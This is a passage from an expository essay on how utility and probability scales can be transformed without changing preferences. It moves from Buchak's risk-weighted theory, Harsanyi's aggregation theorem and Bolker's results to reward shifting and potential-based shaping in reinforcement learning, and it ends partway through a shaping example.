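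So far this matches the earlier account, in which v stayed the same and f became the square root. But the two accounts predict different choices for some other gambles. Suppose she can choose between a coin toss that gives one cup or two and an 82 per cent chance of two cups with none otherwise. With utilities of 0, 0.71 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of about 0.85 and the 82 per cent chance has 0.82, so she prefers the toss. With Buchak's formula, the toss is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 and the 82 per cent chance is worth 0.82², or about 0.67, so she prefers the 82 per cent chance. Her choices can therefore be evidence about which account is right. They can also show that she has stopped maximising expected utility, since an agent who maximises it must treat the sure cup and the 71 per cent gamble as interchangeable parts of a larger gamble.

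We can measure utilities of Buchak's kind from gambles without first knowing r. Wakker (1994) described a way of measuring utility differences that does not depend on how people treat probabilities, and Buchak's theory uses a related method. Suppose someone finds a coin toss between $0 and $120 exactly as good as one between $10 and $100. Raising the lower prize by $10 then makes up for cutting the higher prize by $20. If r is the weight on the better result of a toss,

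r × (u(120) − u(100)) = (1 − r) × (u(10) − u(0)).

If she also finds a toss between $0 and $145 exactly as good as one between $10 and $120, the right-hand side is the same as before, so

r × (u(145) − u(120)) = r × (u(120) − u(100)).

If r is not zero, it cancels, so the step from $120 to $145 adds as much utility as the step from $100 to $120. The method works only if the better prize stays better throughout, because the weights depend on which prize is better. Buchak proves that preferences of a certain kind determine the probabilities and the risk function completely, and the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. The test for cardinal sameness still applies, but to a utility function that excludes the effect of caution.

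Buchak's formula also allows the choices in Allais's problem. Take a version with 100 tickets and suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The safe option pays $1 million on every ticket. The risky option pays $5 million on ten tickets, nothing on one and $1 million on the other 89. With r(p) = p², the risky option is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers the safe option, which is worth 1. Replace the $1 million on those 89 tickets with nothing in both options. The agent now chooses between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and prefers the first. Losing one percentage point of probability matters more in the original choice because it turns a certainty into a risk.

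Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, sets out the main objection, that such an agent can be led to waste money. Suppose the agent with the 100 tickets has chosen the safe option, and a bookmaker then reveals whether the winning ticket is one of the eleven on which the options differ. If it is, the risky option now gives a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. This is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent will pay to switch. If it is not, both options pay $1 million, but suppose the bookmaker has added a small bonus to the risky option in this case. The agent will then pay a little to switch. Either way, the agent pays for the risky option and its bonus, which were available for nothing at the start.

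Buchak replies that only a naive agent would fall for this, because it takes whatever looks best at each step without thinking ahead. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it will keep the safe option. One that foresees the switch may pay the bookmaker not to reveal anything. This also looks wasteful, since keeping the safe option and paying nothing would be better, but Buchak argues that the agent cannot choose that now, because its later choice will depend on what it wants then. Briggs finds the reply coherent but worries that the theory permits too much.

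If the objection succeeds, the coffee drinker became less rational between January and June, but it would not follow that she wants coffee any more or less than before. For our purposes, the more important challenge to Buchak concerns what the risk function represents.

### Wanting certainty

Buchak denies that the risk function represents a desire. In a passage that Stefánsson and Bradley quote, the function "measures how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to understand. They describe two people, Ann and Bob, who value money the same way. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, but Bob will pay no more than $3. Bob will also turn down other bets and try to offset the risks he already faces. He is trying to make the world safer for himself, and people try to make the world a certain way when they desire it to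 be that way.

On their theory, people have desires about chances as well as about outcomes. They build on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which desirability belongs to propositions such as "I get two cups", and add propositions such as "the chance that I get two cups is one half". In January, the drinker found a half chance of two cups half as desirable as two cups for certain. In June, if she still finds the second cup as desirable as the first, she finds that half chance only a quarter as desirable as two cups for certain. The numbers are the same as Buchak's, but here they measure how much she wants the chance. So her values have changed even though her desire for coffee has not, because her values include her desires about chances.

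This has an advantage over a single risk function, because people may feel differently about chances of different things. A professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in a casino may be extremely cautious about his health. If he became equally cautious at the card table, we would naturally say that he had come to care about financial security.

Choices between gambles and sure amounts do not show how much of someone's caution comes from these desires. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the typical person valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, a 50 per cent chance at $36 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. Stefánsson and Bradley treat these figures as exchange rates between chances and money. Someone might value a 50 per cent chance at only $36 because they do not find such chances very desirable, or because the first $36 is worth a lot to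 them compared with the rest of the $100. The drinker's 71 per cent is the same kind of exchange rate.

The two theories also disagree about a choice between two coins. The drinker knows that one is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, but she has no idea which. She can win two cups of coffee by betting on heads with either coin. On Buchak's theory, the bets are equally good, because she is equally confident of winning either. But on Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, chances themselves have desirabilities. The fair coin gives her a half chance of two cups, while the other coin gives her either no chance or certainty. If a half chance has a desirability of 0.25, she should prefer the other coin, whose average desirability is 0.5.

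Most people prefer the fair coin, and that would count against this description of the drinker. If she prefers it because each further increase in the chance adds less desirability than the last, then a 71 per cent chance of two cups must be at least 71 per cent as desirable as two cups for certain. Since she finds one cup just as good as that chance, she must find the first cup considerably more desirable than the second. Stefánsson and Bradley accept this sort of result and suggest that, for most people, each further increase in either money or chance adds less desirability than the last, though the rate of decline differs between the two. This fits the experiments, but it implies that ordinary caution is rarely a pure desire for certainty.

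A defender of expected utility can object that it makes no sense to care about chances for their own sake. Once the drinker has two cups of coffee in front of her, they can say, it shouldn't matter how likely she was to get them. In Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, expected utility theory holds only for agents who don't care about chances in this way. They reply that the objection is a view about what is worth caring about, not a requirement that desires be consistent. We do seem to care about chances in some cases. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that giving someone a fair chance of a good can be valuable even if they don't get it. But fairness is a reason to care about how we treat other people, and it is less clear that it supports caring about our own odds of getting coffee.

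### Two cups from a coin toss

Some theorists would rather redescribe the outcomes than change the theory. If the drinker cares how she came by her coffee, then two cups after a coin toss and two cups for certain are different outcomes, and she can give them different utilities. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) say in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that Bradley largely endorses this strategy in his book on decision theory. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies it to Buchak's theory.

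In Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, an outcome is a pair, made up of what the agent gets and the act that led to it. The utility of each pair is the utility of getting the same thing for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the gamble. The factor for an outcome x is

(r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)) / (chance of x).

Suppose a gamble has a 30 per cent chance of its worst result, a 30 per cent chance of a middling one and a 40 per cent chance of its best. With r(p) = p², the factors are (1 − 0.49)/0.3 = 1.7 for the worst result, (0.49 − 0.16)/0.3 = 1.1 for the middling one and 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 for the best. For the coffee drinker's coin toss, the factors are 1.5 for no coffee and 0.5 for two cups. No coffee after a toss therefore has a utility of 1.5 × 0 = 0, and two cups after a toss have a utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ordinary averaging then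 gives the toss an expected utility of 0.25, the same value as in Buchak's theory.

Buchak had already raised the familiar objection that if we can freely redescribe outcomes so that every act has its own, almost any utilities will fit someone's choices. Pettigrew's factors meet this objection because one risk function and the utilities of sure outcomes determine the utilities of all the pairs.

Buchak also argues that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utilities should belong to ends alone, and "two cups from a coin toss" mixes a means with an end. Pettigrew answers with an example in the spirit of the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone may reasonably think it worse to kill a person than for someone else to kill them, so the act can affect how bad the outcome is. Killing is a moral matter and a coin toss for coffee is not, but Pettigrew sees no reason why this should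 make a difference. In both cases, we can take the value of a reference case, such as a death the agent did not cause or two cups for certain, and adjust it for the act.

The adjustment is flawed because it depends on where we put the zero. If we add 1 to each of the drinker's utilities for sure outcomes, none, one and two cups have utilities of 1, 1.5 and 2. This should change nothing, and the toss is still worth 0.25 less than the sure cup (1.25 against 1.5). But no coffee after a toss now has a utility of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, while two cups after a toss have a utility of only 0.5 × 2 = 1, so winning the toss is now worse than losing it, although it was better with the old zero.

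The uniqueness theorem would rule this out, but it applies only if the drinker ranks all lotteries over the outcomes. Nobody can offer her "two cups from a coin toss" for certain, so she has no preferences that would settle how good it is. Pettigrew suggests that a cautious person values the worst result of a gamble more than the same result for certain, because the gamble at least gave her a chance of something better. Someone could have this attitude, but the formula implies it only when the worst result has positive utility. If the utility is negative, the same factor makes the result worse.

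There is also a practical objection. The philosopher Schwarz reports that Mongin and Baccelli think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret by redescribing outcomes in this way. Schwarz prefers to keep the expected utility formula and put such attitudes into the utilities, but concedes that Mongin and Baccelli may be right for some applications.

On Pettigrew's account, whether the drinker's values have changed depends on which utilities we count. With the original zero, the utility of two cups after a coin toss fell from 1 in January to 0.5 in June, so she now cares about something that made no difference to her before. But the utilities of the reference cases, which Pettigrew regards as the closest we can get to the value of an outcome in itself, are still 0, 0.5 and 1.

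## Different formulas and probabilities that give the same choices

The uniqueness theorem assumes that we rank lotteries by their average utility and that the probabilities are fixed in advance. If we use a different formula, or also infer the probabilities from the agent's preferences, two utility functions can express the same preferences without being positive affine transformations of each other.

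### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose we replace each of the three-outcome agent's utilities u with exp(u), which is about 2.718 raised to the power u. The utilities of bad, middling and good change from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 1, 1.65 and 2.72. If we still average as usual, some of the agent's choices change, as they did when we squared the utilities. For example, a 40 per cent chance of good, with bad otherwise, averages 1.69, so the agent now prefers it to middling.

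We can reverse this change by using another kind of average. To find a geometric mean, we raise each value to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The gamble's geometric mean is 2.72^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 1.49, which is less than 1.65, so the agent refuses it after all. The same is true of every other lottery, because

exp(u(x₁))^p₁ × exp(u(x₂))^p₂ × … = exp(p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …).

The right-hand side is exp of the lottery's expected utility. Since exp is increasing, the geometric mean ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility did. But middling is now 38 per cent of the way from bad to good, rather than halfway.

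*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), a LessWrong post, proves the same result for a family of averages. We pick a continuous increasing function f, apply it to each outcome's value, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo f. The natural logarithm gives the geometric mean, and f(V) = −1/V gives the harmonic mean. To use the harmonic mean for our agent, we can subtract 2 from each utility to make them all negative, which gives −2, −1.5 and −1. Undoing f turns these into values of V of 0.5, 0.67 and 1. The 40 per cent gamble has a harmonic mean of 1/(0.4/1 + 0.6/0.5) = 0.625, which is less than 0.67, so the agent again prefers middling.

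Each of these formulas has its own version of the uniqueness theorem. Replacing u with au + b raises exp(u) to the power a and multiplies the result by a positive number. With geometric means, both of those changes therefore leave the agent's preferences the same, but adding a constant can change them. If we add 1 to the agent's values of 1, 1.65 and 2.72, it will give up middling for a 46 per cent chance of good, when before it required at least 50 per cent.

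A new formula of this kind doesn't describe any new preferences. As StrivingForLegibility points out, none of these averages can represent a group that would rather toss a coin for a prize than give it to one member outright, because such a group violates the four conditions.

Theorists usually avoid the question of which formula to use by building one into the definition of utility. In *Lessons from economics*, John Broome explains that "utility" in expected utility theory means the value of a function that represents preferences "in an expectational way". He complains that economists also use the word for how good something is for a person. The two meanings are easy to confuse when we add up different people's utilities.

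### Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism

Utilitarians think that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. According to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the classical utilitarians said very little about why we should add up well-being rather than, for example, give extra weight to people who are badly off. John Harsanyi thought that his 1955 aggregation theorem filled this gap.

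Suppose each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four conditions, and so does an overall ranking of the same lotteries. Suppose also that one lottery is at least as good overall as another whenever it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Then a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with positive weights, represents the overall ranking.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities are derived from choices between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose two people have utilities of 0, 0.71 and 1 for no coffee, one cup and two cups, like the coffee drinker in June. Each wants the second cup as much as the first, so their strengths of preference are 0, 0.5 and 1. We have two cups to give out, and we weight the two people equally. Their utilities add up to about 1.41 if each gets a cup, and to 1 if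 one person gets both. But if strength of preference is the right measure of well-being, total well-being is 1 either way, and a utilitarian should be indifferent. Harsanyi's sum would then add up the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to people who have little. Prioritarians, who disagree with utilitarians, favour a rule of this kind.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate two objections. Sen objects that nobody has shown that utilities measured from gambles are cardinally the same as well-being. Weymark objects that expected utility is only one way of representing preferences over lotteries. If we replaced each person's utility u with exp(u) and used geometric means, we would get the same overall ranking by multiplying people's values instead of adding them. So it seems to have no moral significance that one of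 the available formulas is a sum.

The uniqueness theorem creates another problem because it lets us choose each person's unit separately. If we doubled one person's utilities, we would still describe their preferences correctly, but we would double their influence on an unweighted total. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore supported at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and defends him only against the objection about well-being.

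Harsanyi seems not to have understood that objection. In 1976, Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a character who speaks for Sen admits that his welfare numbers come from introspection and that nobody could infer them from his behaviour. In 1977, Harsanyi complained that Sen wanted us to choose as utilitarians do while using words that disguised the fact.

### Four attempts to rescue the argument

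Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse pointed out that expected utility theory involves mixing lotteries as well as ranking them. Mixing two lotteries means using chance to decide between them. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. The values exp(u) don't work like this. An equal mixture of bad and good has a value of 1.65, but the average of their separate values, 1 and 2.72, is 1.86. If we require mixing to correspond to ordinary averaging, only positive affine transformations remain, and utility seems to be cardinal after all.

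Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory, but denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to treat utility as cardinal. An earlier version of the paper argues that the original criticism still applies once we include mixing. The philosopher Edward Elliott's comparison with length, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, helps to explain why it might. A 2-metre rod joined to a 3-metre rod is 5 metres long, so lengths add up. But if we instead assign the number 10^x to a rod x metres long, the two rods have lengths of 100 and 1,000 and the joined rod has a length of 100,000, so lengths multiply. Both scales describe the rods correctly. Similarly, ordinary averages and geometric means both describe mixing correctly, and the greater simplicity of ordinary averages doesn't show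 that they measure well-being.

Other defences do not rely on mixing. According to Weymark, Broome makes another proposal that uses strength of preference as well as the axioms of expected utility. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Risse has developed a defence, suggested by Weymark, that starts from an independent account of well-being based on idealised desires. These defences may work, but they need more than Harsanyi's theorem, because they need something other than gambles to determine how much better one outcome is than another.

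Fleurbaey and Mongin instead start with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by adding up some measure of well-being, and ask whether this ranking can be extended to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's conditions. In the coffee example, a utilitarian who adds up strengths of preference thinks it equally good to give each person a cup, to give the first person both, or to give the second person both. By independence, tossing a coin to decide who gets both cups must be just as good as giving each person one. But both people prefer one cup for certain, with a utility of 0.71, to an even chance of two, with an expected utility of 0.5. Harsanyi's conditions therefore require that giving each person a cup be better than tossing the coin.

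This utilitarian has to give up one of the conditions or measure well-being differently. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under some technical assumptions, the only measures that avoid these conflicts are cardinally the same as people's utilities for gambles. The argument is persuasive if we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions. A critic could reply that the two people are simply too cautious about coffee, and that we needn't follow their preferences between gambles even when they agree.

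Greaves questions whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for Harsanyi to have got it wrong. We can't say whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly unclear before decision theory. People more or less agreed on which lives were better, but their use of the word did not settle how much better one life was than another. Harsanyi could therefore choose a more precise meaning, as physicists did when relativity showed that "mass" could refer to two different quantities.

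If Greaves is right, Harsanyi neither made a mistake nor changed the subject. But his theorem supports utilitarianism only in a sense that he chose, and in the older sense utilitarianism may be neither true nor false. Greaves's reply also holds only if no better measure of well-being would settle what the word already meant. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever in the brain makes people happy, and doubts that either would show how much a change matters.

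We could also measure well-being by using trades between separate parts of a life, such as Monday's coffee and Tuesday's. Greaves accepts that this could work mathematically, but says we would need to find parts of a life that contribute separately to well-being. If we found them, the two coffee drinkers would have a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on gambles, and Sen's question would have a definite answer.

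### When the probabilities can change too

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Stefánsson and Bradley extended to desires about chances, the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they were true. We then infer both its probabilities and its utilities from this ranking. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true,

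U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B))/(P(A) + P(B)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave conditions under which such probabilities and utilities exist and showed how far the preferences determine them. They leave more freedom than a choice of zero and unit. For any proposition with probability P and utility U, we can replace these numbers with

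P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, so that the ranking is not reversed.
- cU + d is greater than 0 for every proposition with a positive probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.
- cU + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

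The preferences stay the same for two reasons. First, U′ is a correct average under the new probabilities. We have P′ = cPU + dP and P′U′ = aPU + bP. When A and B cannot both be true, P for "A or B" is the sum of P(A) and P(B), and by the averaging formula the PU terms add in the same way, so P′ and P′U′ do too. Second, U′ always rises with U, because its slope, (ad − bc)/(cU + d)², is positive. If c is 0 and d is 1, the probabilities do not change and U′ is a positive affine transformation of U.

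Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, best, middle and worst, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. These values meet the conditions because ad − bc is 1, cU + d is never below 0.5, and the average utility of the three worlds is 0, so cU + d is 1 for the certain proposition. The new probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the new utilities are 2/3, 0 and −2.

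Now consider the news that either the best world or the worst is the actual one. With the old numbers, each of the two is equally likely, so the news has a utility of 0, the same as the middle world. With the new numbers, its utility is

(1/2 × 2/3 + 1/6 × (−2))/(1/2 + 1/6) = (1/3 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 0.

The agent is again indifferent between this news and the middle world. The order of all the other propositions is the same too:

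| News | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best or middle | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Best or worst | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle or worst | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Worst | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The middle world was halfway between worst and best, and is now (0 + 2)/(2/3 + 2) = 3/4 of the way up, although no preference has changed. In the proof of the uniqueness theorem, we located an outcome by finding a gamble between two others that the agent found exactly as good. Here that gamble is the news "best or worst". Given this news, the probability of the best world is 1/2 with the old numbers and 3/4 with the new ones, because best is now three times as likely as worst. The agent is indifferent between the middle world and this news in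 both cases, but we can use that indifference to place the middle world only if we already know the probabilities.

With seven propositions, we could also change the numbers in other ways without affecting the ranking. Bolker's result applies to sets in which we can keep dividing any proposition into more specific ones, for example by adding the results of coin tosses. In such a set, only these transformations leave all the preferences the same.

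Even then, c can be anything between −1 and 1 if no proposition has a utility above 1 or below −1. The middle world's place on the scale is (1 + c)/2. When c is 0.9, the worst world has a probability of about 0.03 and a utility of −10, and the middle world is 95 per cent of the way up. The preferences therefore determine only that the middle world lies somewhere between the other two. With n outcomes, n − 3 numbers are meaningful, compared with n − 2 when we know the probabilities.

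### Three ways to restore uniqueness

The simplest way to rule out these transformations is to use known probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If P′ has to equal P, then cU + d must be 1 at every level of utility. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, c must then be 0 and d must be 1, which leaves only positive affine transformations.

The agent's utilities may also have no upper or lower limit. In that case, c has to be 0. If c is positive, cU + d becomes negative when U is low enough (below −1,000 if c = 0.001 and d = 1), and if c is negative, it becomes negative when U is high enough. If utilities are limited in even one direction, c can take other values. This condition for uniqueness is demanding, because the agent's preferences among ordinary results would then determine its probabilities only if it also had preferences about unimaginably good and bad ones.

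Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, instead has the agent rank conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is cancelled", as well as propositions, such as "the trip is cancelled". Bradley proves that if preferences over this larger set satisfy certain conditions, they determine the probabilities completely. They also determine the utilities except for the unit, once we give the proposition that is certain to be true a utility of 0.

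The three worlds show how this helps. Compare these two prospects:

- If the actual world is best or middle, it is best.
- If the actual world is middle or worst, it is middle.

In Bradley's theory, the value of such a prospect is the probability of its "if" clause times the improvement it would bring if that clause were true. With the old numbers, the first prospect has a 2/3 chance of raising utility from 1/2 to 1, and the second has a 2/3 chance of raising it from −1/2 to 0. Both are worth 1/3, so the agent is indifferent. With the new numbers, the first prospect is worth 5/6 × (2/3 − 2/5) = 2/9 and the second is worth 1/2 × (0 + 2/3) = 1/3. The agent now prefers the second, so the old and new numbers no longer express the same preferences.

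However, we may not be able to observe these preferences. Bradley accepts that choices would only indirectly reflect an agent's attitudes to conditional prospects. The proof also requires the agent to have many propositions that work like fair coins, in that each is as likely to be true as false and doesn't affect how much the agent wants anything else. If someone has no settled attitude to conditional prospects, we can't use Bradley's theorem to work out which probabilities to give them.

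### Money in the rain

A simpler example also exchanges probability for utility. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent and gives each pound a utility of 1 whatever the weather. A ticket that pays £8 if it rains has an expected utility of 0.25 × 8 = 2, so it is as good as £2 for certain.

We could instead say that this person thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance, and that each pound gives them a utility of 0.5 if it rains and 1.5 if it is dry. The ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, as before, and a sure £2 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 2. Every other bet on the weather also keeps its value, because the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by the utility of a pound in that weather is unchanged.

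In general, if p(s) is the old probability of a state of the world s, we can choose a new probability q(s) and replace u(x) with u(x)p(s)/q(s). Elliott points out that q can be almost unrelated to p, as long as it gives a positive probability to every state that p does. We could even say that the person is 90 per cent sure of rain, if we also say that a pound is worth 27 times as much to them when it is dry. Putting limits on utility does not change this.

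People who price financial contracts often use this freedom by working with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to states in which people would value another dollar more, and then treating a dollar as worth the same in every state.

Choices reveal some of the ways in which utility depends on the state. Someone may prefer having an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it is dry to having the same item in both states, and like the reverse arrangement least. We can't explain this with one fixed utility for each item, whatever the probabilities. But if everything is worth twice as much in one state as in another, the choices look the same as if that state's odds relative to the other were doubled.

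The usual solution is to assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. The two-door question that might have tested the bank clients' beliefs relies on this assumption, which seems safe there because €10,000 is surely worth the same behind either door. The assumption would be much less safe if we inferred someone's beliefs about fire from a bet that their house will burn down, since they would probably need the money more if it did.

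If we know the probabilities, multiplying the utilities in only one state can change the agent's choices, but we can still add a different constant in each state without changing them. For example, adding 5 to the utility of every result on a dry day raises the expected utility of every bet by the same amount, because the agent's choice of bet doesn't affect the weather.

### Are beliefs and values separate things?

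If we can change an agent's probabilities and offset the change by adjusting its utilities, so that all its preferences stay the same, we may wonder whether the agent really has separate beliefs and values. Elliott distinguishes constructivists, who think that preferences are basic and that probabilities only describe patterns in them, from realists, who think that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them.

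A diagram makes the constructivist view of Jeffrey's theory attractive. We can draw each proposition as an arrow that goes P units to the right and PU units up, or down if U is negative. The slope of the arrow is then U, and we find the arrow for "A or B" by placing the arrows for A and B end to end. The agent prefers arrows that point further anticlockwise. Bolker's transformations only change the axes we use to describe the arrows. If no axes are special, we could say that "probability" just measures how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, and that probability and utility have no meaning apart from each other.

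Elliott defends a form of realism but agrees that many changes to the numbers mean nothing. For example, we can replace each probability p with 10^p if we also change the formula, so that we raise each new number to the power of the outcome's utility and multiply the results. The 40 per cent gamble on good is then worth (10^0.4)^1 × (10^0.6)^0 = 2.51. Middling for certain is worth 10^0.5 = 3.16, so the three-outcome agent still refuses the gamble. Elliott thinks this describes the same beliefs on another scale, just as we could replace each length x with 10^x and still describe the same lengths.

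Roughly, Elliott's test is whether we can convert the old probabilities into the new ones without using the utilities, and the old utilities into the new ones without using anything else. The same conversion must work for every agent the theory covers. Replacing u with exp(u) and using geometric means passes. Changing the utility of money in the rain fails, because an old utility of 1 becomes 0.5 in one state and 1.5 in another.

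The new numbers for the three worlds also fail this standard. All three worlds had a probability of 1/3, so no rule that depends only on probability could change them to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. It therefore treats the old and new numbers as describing agents with the same preferences but different beliefs and values.

A realist can use the test to decide what to count as a real difference, but it is unlikely to persuade a constructivist. It assumes that beliefs and values are separate causes of preferences, which the constructivist denies.

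We can't settle the matter by waiting for the agent to learn something. If it learns that the worst world is not the actual one, the old probabilities of the other two become 1/2 and 1/2, and the new ones become 3/5 and 2/5. Both still give the same ranking of everything that remains possible.

The two sets of numbers describe a change in the agent differently. Suppose that the agent starts to mind the worst world less, so that its old utility rises from −1 to −0.5 while the three worlds remain equally likely. The agent now prefers the news "best or worst" to the middle world. If we had been using the new numbers, we would have to say that the agent's beliefs had changed as well as its values. This is because its preferences now allow only probabilities of the form (cU + d)/3, and no choice of c and d gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when the utilities are 1, 0 and −0.5.

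If the agent has learned nothing about which world is actual, a realist can reasonably count this against the new numbers, because beliefs should respond to evidence, not to how much the agent minds a result. A constructivist can agree that the old numbers are more convenient here, but would deny any further fact about whether the agent's beliefs changed.

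## Rewards of a learning agent, shifted and rescaled

Someone who builds a learning agent also has to choose numbers, but usually assigns them to single steps rather than to final outcomes. In reinforcement learning, an agent is always in some state, such as a square on a grid. Each action moves it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and gives it a number called a reward. The return is the total reward it collects over one run. Designers often discount later rewards, so a reward t steps after the start counts for γ^t times its size, where γ is now a number a little below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return.

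If we treat each complete run as an outcome and its return as that outcome's utility, the agent maximises expected utility, and the uniqueness theorem applies to its returns. But designers change the rewards of individual steps, and adding a constant to every reward does not always add the same amount to every return.

### One more point for every step

Suppose an agent can take a short route, which ends after one step with a reward of 5, or a long route, which lasts four steps with a reward of 1 each. Without discounting, the returns are 5 and 4, so the agent takes the short route. If we add 1 to every reward, the returns become 6 and 8, and the agent switches to the long route. Adding c to every reward raises the returns by c and 4c, so the agent switches once c is above one third. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the choice, since it scales both returns equally.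 For example, doubling the rewards gives returns of 10 and 8, so the agent still takes the short route.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid on which the agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible. Subtracting the average reward, which is −1, makes every reward 0, and it no longer matters whether the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every original reward instead makes each one +1, so the best policy is to wander forever without reaching the goal.

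The ice cream puzzle contained the same mistake, because the constant was added to both flavours but not to "neither". Here, the agent on the short route gets nothing extra for the steps it would still be taking on the long one. We can correct this by treating the end of a run as a state where the agent stays forever, receiving a reward of 0 on each step, and adding the constant there too. With γ = 0.9, the short and long routes have returns of 5 and 3.44 before the constant is added. An extra point on every step forever adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each return, making them 15 and 13.44, so the agent still takes the short route.

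Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of any run that never ends. If every run lasts T steps, the return rises by cT without discounting and by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) with discounting. In each case, every run gains the same amount, so the agent's preferences do not change.

What an agent learns can depend heavily on whether a failure ends the run. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. A robot that was about to fall lost 10 points and went back to a starting position. In one version of the task, the rewards it earned afterwards still counted, and in the other they did not. With a common algorithm called TD3, the humanoid robot learned a policy that needed about 112 resets in 10,000 steps in the first version and 0.4 in the second. In the second version, a fall lost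 the robot all its later rewards as well as the 10 points. Adding a positive constant to every reward would make that loss larger, but it would not change the best policy in the first version.

The problem also arises when we compare parts of runs. People who train agents often watch two short clips and say which they prefer, and a popular model predicts their answers by adding up the rewards in each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses a point per step. One clip shows a single step towards what the viewer believes is a dead end, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. The totals are −1 and −2, so the model wrongly predicts that the viewer will prefer the dead end. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to 1 and 2 and reverses the prediction, although it would not affect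 preferences between endless runs. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding to each clip's total an estimate of the reward still to come.

### Hints that cancel out

Designers often want to reward progress so that the agent learns faster. Potential-based shaping, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, does this without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for a step from s to s′ with

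R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step towards a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a step back usually costs something. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the end state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends, provided that the potentials are bounded, because γ^TΦ(s_T) then shrinks towards 0 as T grows. Either way, every run from s₀ loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

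For example, let the start have a potential of 2, the next three states on the long route potentials of 3, 5 and 4, and the end a potential of 0. Without discounting, the rewards on the long route change as follows:

| Step | Old reward | Potential before | Potential after | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
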